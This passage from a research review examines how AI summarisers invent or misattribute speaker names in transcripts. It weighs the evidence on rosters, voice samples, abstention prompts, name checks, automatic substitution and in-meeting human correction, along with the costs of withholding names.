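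Recent evidence is mixed on whether models say when a source lacks information. Two of the three models in Wang and Song's test always abstained when a short text lacked the detail requested, and the high scores in HALC-Bench also suggest that models abstain in such cases. But Gemini 3 Flash gave names to about half of the council speakers for whom annotators found no name.

Both tests let the models abstain, so the option to abstain can't explain the difference. Names that the annotators overlooked may explain some of it, but the transcripts probably also matter. They were long and contained many people's names, any of which the model might attach to the wrong speaker, while Wang and Song's texts described one person. The near-perfect results on short texts are therefore a poor guide to how often a model will leave speakers unnamed in long meetings and panel discussions, which are more like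 the council transcripts.

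## Methods that reduce invented names, and what they cost

Telling the model who might be speaking is the best-tested way to improve the names in a summary. On synthetic meetings, this kind of background raised one system's accuracy at naming the person responsible for a task from 48.5% to 69.0%. Other methods let the model leave a name out, and others check the names after the model has written them. Some of these methods turn invented names into misattributions, so a study's results depend on which of the two errors it counted.

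### Supplying names and voices

Porada and colleagues at the meeting-notes company Otter.ai built *OSynth* to measure how much background information helps. Each of its 160 simulated organisations has its own staff, projects, emails and calendar. The main test used 238 meetings from 15 of the organisations, with three levels of context. The last two columns show how accurately each system named the person responsible for a task.

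| Context | What the system received | OpenAI system | Gemini system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | The recording | 48.5% | 6.9% |
| Earlier meetings | Also its own transcripts, summaries and task lists from earlier meetings | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| Full | Also staff names and roles, a voice sample for each person, emails, slides and the agenda | 69.0% | 63.0% |

Giving the system its own earlier output made almost no difference. That output contained only names the system had already produced, so it could repeat a mistake but was unlikely to correct one. For one of Devon Ashby's tasks, the OpenAI system wrote "Bevan" from the audio alone and "Devin" when it also received its earlier output.

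Full context helped because the systems could choose names from a roster, which in *OSynth* lists about 13 people on average, instead of coming up with names themselves. A model given only audio can write a name that nobody at the meeting has. Suppose the Gombe podcast supplied a roster listing Tom Reed as host, Ruth Okello as guest and Maria Santos as producer. The model could then match the questions to Reed and the answers to Okello, and would be less likely to write "Jane Goodall". A list of the three names without their roles would still rule out Goodall, but the model would have to guess which name belonged to which voice.

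The two columns aren't comparable, because Porada and colleagues scored the systems differently. The OpenAI system got partial credit for part of a name, while the Gemini system had to match the full name exactly. If people at a meeting only ever say "Devon", a system given only the audio can't determine the surname, so "Devon" scores zero under exact matching. Much of the Gemini system's improvement may therefore come from adding surnames.

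These figures also don't show how often either system invented a name, because "Unassigned", a misheard name and the wrong colleague's name all count as errors too. If "Bevan" and "Devin" were only misheard, the roster corrected a spelling and didn't prevent an invention.

A measure closer to speaker naming is how consistently a system gave the same person the same name across meetings. For the OpenAI system, consistency rose from 22.0% with audio alone to 47.6% with full context. For the Gemini system, it rose from 26.5% to 34.9%, but the margins of error overlap. Even with a voice sample for every colleague, both systems were inconsistent more than half the time.

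Porada and colleagues also tested voice samples and text separately, using the OpenAI system on an earlier set of 50 meetings.

| Added to the earlier-meetings level | Accuracy at naming the person responsible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.4% |
| Voice samples | 69.8% |
| Text (staff list, emails, slides and agendas) | 75.2% |
| Both | 79.2% |

The paper describes voice samples and text as complementary, but their benefits mostly overlap. Voice samples added 17.4 points by themselves and only 4.0 on top of the text. An organisation that doesn't want to collect recordings of its employees' voices could apparently get most of the improvement from text alone. It is unclear how much a staff list would help by itself, because the test added it together with the emails, slides and agendas.

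It is also unknown how well these gains carry over to real recordings. The researchers tested eight real meetings, and the summaries were slightly more faithful with extra context. But that context was only the meeting's title and the system's earlier output, and the model that judged faithfulness was instructed to ignore who said what.

### When a roster leads to a wrong name

A roster can also lead a system to give a wrong name where it would otherwise give none. In one passage from Porada and colleagues, an employee called Yuki says "Already doing it." The OpenAI system labelled the voice "Unknown speaker" at the first two levels of context, but with full context it wrote "Darren Okafor", the name of a colleague. Unless this is a misprint, the extra context made the label worse. The researchers use the passage to show that the system got more technical terms right, and they don't comment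 on the name.

Yuki presumably had a voice sample on file, so in this case the system chose the wrong colleague. Errors with visitors are more predictable, because the voice-matching instructions require one of the listed names. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 90% of voices belong to people on the roster and the system names 85% of those correctly. Every other voice gets the wrong name from the roster. Now suppose the system can also answer "none of these", and does so for 70% of visitors and, by mistake, for 5% of people on the roster, whether or not it would have named them correctly.

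| Rule | Right name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose from the roster | 76.5% | 23.5% | 0% |
| May answer "none of these" | 72.7% | 15.8% | 11.5% |

The option to withhold names removes two wrong names for every right name lost. It would be less useful for an internal meeting with no visitors, because most of the withheld names would be right.

Lists of expected names can also cause a different problem when the transcript is poor. Porada and colleagues gave a language model lists of names and technical terms and had it correct misspellings. The Gemini model tended to change words that were already right, so they added an instruction to leave a turn unchanged when in doubt.

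They also built a third system from open-source parts, whose transcripts had a word error rate of about 56%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the correcting and, despite instructions not to paraphrase or summarise, shortened the turns by 25% on average across ten meetings. A correction step that deletes words could also delete the line in which a speaker introduces herself, and nothing in the summary would show that the line was missing.

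### Letting the model leave a name out

The simplest precaution while summarising is to keep the anonymous labels. "Speaker 2 says the chimpanzees kept their distance for months" is clumsy, but it requires no guessing, and someone who recognises the voice can later replace the label throughout the summary. This works only as well as the diarization, because if two people share a label, the summary will still combine what they said.

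Roles such as "the host" and "the guest" read better, but they cause problems when several people share a role. In a study of recorded home visits, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to give each voice label a role, then merged the labels with the same role. With GPT-4.1, this cut the share of speech credited to the wrong voice from 8.2% to 3.3%. However, the people in those recordings mostly had distinct roles, such as therapist, patient and son.

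In office meetings, where several participants might all be developers, a small open model called Qwen 3 8B raised the share of speech credited to the wrong voice from 6.3% with no model to 8.4%. GPT-4.1 reduced it to 4.6%. "The guest" is therefore a fairly safe label in an interview with one guest, but "a developer" may merge several people into one.

The same study offers some evidence on whether a model should answer only when it is sure. When two ways of comparing voices disagreed about a stretch of speech, GPT-4.1 read the surrounding conversation and chose a speaker. When its choice was always final, 8.5% of speech was assigned to the wrong voice, slightly more than without its help. When its choice counted only if it reported high confidence, and then as one vote of three, 7.9% was assigned to the wrong voice. Missed speech rose from 8.8% to 9.0%, probably because the software dropped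 stretches with no confident label.

Caution reduced the share of speech credited to the wrong person by about half a percentage point, but lost about a quarter of a point of speech. The net benefit was worthwhile but small, and it was measured on only ten recordings. Part of the gain may also have come from the voting.

For names, the equivalent is a prompt that lets the model answer "not stated". Martin and Venugopal let their model answer "NA" for council speakers it couldn't identify, but it still named about half of the speakers for whom annotators found no name, so the option isn't enough by itself. They didn't run the same transcripts without the option, so its effect is unknown. There seems to be no published comparison of how often a model invents speaker names with and without such an option.

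A stricter prompt would ask for evidence before the summary, for instance:

> For each voice, quote the line that shows who is speaking and explain how it does so. If there is no such line, write "not stated". Then write the summary, naming only the speakers you identified this way.

For the Gombe transcript without a roster, the model might produce this if it were trying to justify the names in the bad summary:

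| Voice | Name | Line quoted | Does the line identify the voice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker 1 | Maria | "Maria found your notebooks from that year" | No, Speaker 1 is talking about Maria |
| Speaker 2 | Jane Goodall | "How long were you at Gombe" | No, many people have been to Gombe |

Both quotations are real, so software that only checked whether they appear in the transcript would accept both names. But a person can still judge two lines much faster than a whole transcript. A second model could also judge them, and deciding whether one sentence identifies a speaker should be easier than finding every error in a summary. This hasn't been measured for speaker names either, though, and a form with a space for a name may itself make the model more likely to fill it in.

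### Checking the names afterwards

Software can search the transcript for each name in the summary and remove any it doesn't find, as Martin and Venugopal's software did with the council speakers. The table shows how a similar check would treat possible names for the speakers in the Gombe interview.

| Name in the summary | Situation | What the check does |
|---|---|---|
| "Jane Goodall" for Speaker 2 | Nobody says the name | Removes it, correctly |
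| "Maria" for Speaker 1 | Speaker 1 mentions Maria | Keeps it, wrongly |
| "Ruth Okello" for Speaker 2 | The name is only in the podcast's description, which the model received | Removes it, wrongly |
| "Maria" for a third voice that says "I'm Maria" | The recogniser wrote "Marina" throughout, and the summary corrected it | Removes it, wrongly |

The third case is easy to fix by searching everything the model received instead of just the transcript. The fourth is harder, because a check that accepts similar-sounding names would keep the corrected "Maria" but would also accept an invented name that happened to resemble a word in the transcript. No version of the check helps with the second case, because it tests whether a name occurs, not whose name it is. This gap is serious because most of the council model's completely wrong names did occur elsewhere in the transcript.

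A check like this could be quite effective, though, when nobody says a usable name. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three commercial AI scribes, describes a consultation in which the patient's first name is inaudible. One scribe supplied a specific name anyway and used it throughout the note. Searching the transcript for that name would have caught the error, unless the speech recogniser had already put it there.

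Software could also withhold a name when the model's internal activity suggests it should abstain, but the abstention network described earlier hardly reduced unsupported answers when a passage lacked the answer.

Once a check finds an unsupported name, software can replace it with one from the source. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*. Their software looked for names and numbers in a summary that the article didn't contain. It then made alternative versions of the summary, each with a substitute of the same type from the article, such as another person or date. A model trained to recognise faithful summaries chose between these versions and the original.

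The software was tested on BBC article summaries written by BART, a now-outdated summariser. The software changed 13.3% of the summaries, and two experts judged a sample of 95 changed ones.

| Judgement | Before replacement | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the article | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Contains unsupported additions | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Misrepresents something in the article | 1.7% | 29.1% |

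The share of faithful summaries rose by more than the margins of error (roughly 10 to 12 points either way) could explain, although the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. But much of the fall in unsupported additions came from one kind of error replacing another, so counting only additions would make it look as if the method removed nearly nine tenths of the problem.

Many of the remaining failures occur when the article contains no correct substitute. One summary gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87. The article didn't state his age, and the software could only substitute another number from the article, so it changed 87 to 39. Kohl was in fact 87, so the correction replaced a true but unsupported detail with a false one.

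When a transcript doesn't name a speaker, the software has no correct name to substitute. The only person named in the Gombe transcript is Maria, so the software could only choose between "Maria interviews Jane Goodall" and "Maria interviews Maria", which are both wrong. Adding "an unnamed guest" to the candidates would give it a correct option, but the software would also have to change "her" and "she" later in the summary.

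Automatic scores might discourage developers from using a method like this. On the changed summaries, the replacements lowered a version of ROUGE from 38.6 to 36.6, although they made the summaries more faithful. The researchers attribute the drop to the original summaries having earned credit for matching unsupported details in the journalists' versions.

### Asking people to correct the names

People who were at a meeting know who said what, so they can fix errors that no text-based check would find. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets participants do this during the meeting. Each participant first records a few seconds of speech and gives a name. The system then shows a running summary of who said what, and anyone who spots a mistake can say something like "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting;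 it was Rosa."

A language model finds the wrongly credited words and credits them to Rosa in the transcript. If the corrected stretch is between 5 and 20 seconds long, the system also keeps it as another sample of her voice, which should prevent some later mistakes. On recorded meetings, the method reduced the amount of speech credited to the wrong person by 52.7%.

The corrections in that test came from a language model that had the correct transcript, not from people. The researchers checked the simulated corrections on eight meetings and found that 78.9% were right. Real participants would have less information and other things to think about. The system shows a summary because the researchers found in early trials that they couldn't follow a running transcript while taking part in the conversation. But summaries introduce errors, so a participant may "correct" a transcript that was right.

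Corrections also fix only the errors somebody notices. In one example, the speech recogniser had merged four turns. A participant corrected the transcript to credit "I can explain it" to the person who said it. The same person had also made the longest remark in the passage, about the state of some code, but the finished transcript still credited that remark to someone else.

Most readers of a summary are in a worse position, because they weren't there. Telling them to be sceptical may not help much. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of product reviews, participants mostly said they trusted the individual reviews more. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it the more influential. Some were influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful. Shopping differs from remembering who spoke, but a reader could similarly doubt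 summaries in general and still believe that Goodall was the guest.

Even people who were present may become less reliable judges after reading a wrong account. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime, then asked them questions about it, five of which were misleading. They found that a chatbot built on a language model amplified false memories.

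That study tested leading questions, not summaries, so it is only indirect evidence. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about police reports, which AI systems increasingly write and in which a mistake could affect a court case. If the effect extends to speaker names, it would be best to ask participants to name the speakers before showing them a summary that includes names.

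### The cost of withholding names

Any rule strict enough to remove "Jane Goodall" from a summary when the guest was someone else will also remove her name when she was the guest. A listener searching for her interviews would then miss this one, and she would get no credit for what she said. Models already credit people unevenly. In AttriBench, they left out Black women's names more often than White men's, even when the authors were equally well known.

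Name checks could make this worse. Martin and Venugopal matched council speakers to voter records using a method designed to tolerate spelling errors in the transcripts. Names that their software classified as African in origin made up 3.7% of the successful matches and 6.2% of the failures. The gap may have other causes, such as differences in who is registered to vote, but it is a reason to test whether a name check removes some groups' names more often than others.

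Leaving names out can also make a summary vague. If four sentences about a panel discussion begin with "a participant", the reader can't tell whether they refer to the same person. Labels like "Speaker 3" avoid this but make the summary somewhat harder to read. It's unclear how much readers mind either wording, although podcast listeners in a Spotify survey did ask for names.

How much a missing name matters depends on what the summary is for. In a task list, "Unassigned" is a nuisance, but it prompts someone to ask whose job it is. In the *OSynth* meeting where the system gave Darren's task to "Ryan", the error would also have been fairly easy to notice, because nobody there was called Ryan. A wrong name from the staff list is harder to spot. That colleague may start on someone else's work, while the person who promised to do it finds nothing under their own name.
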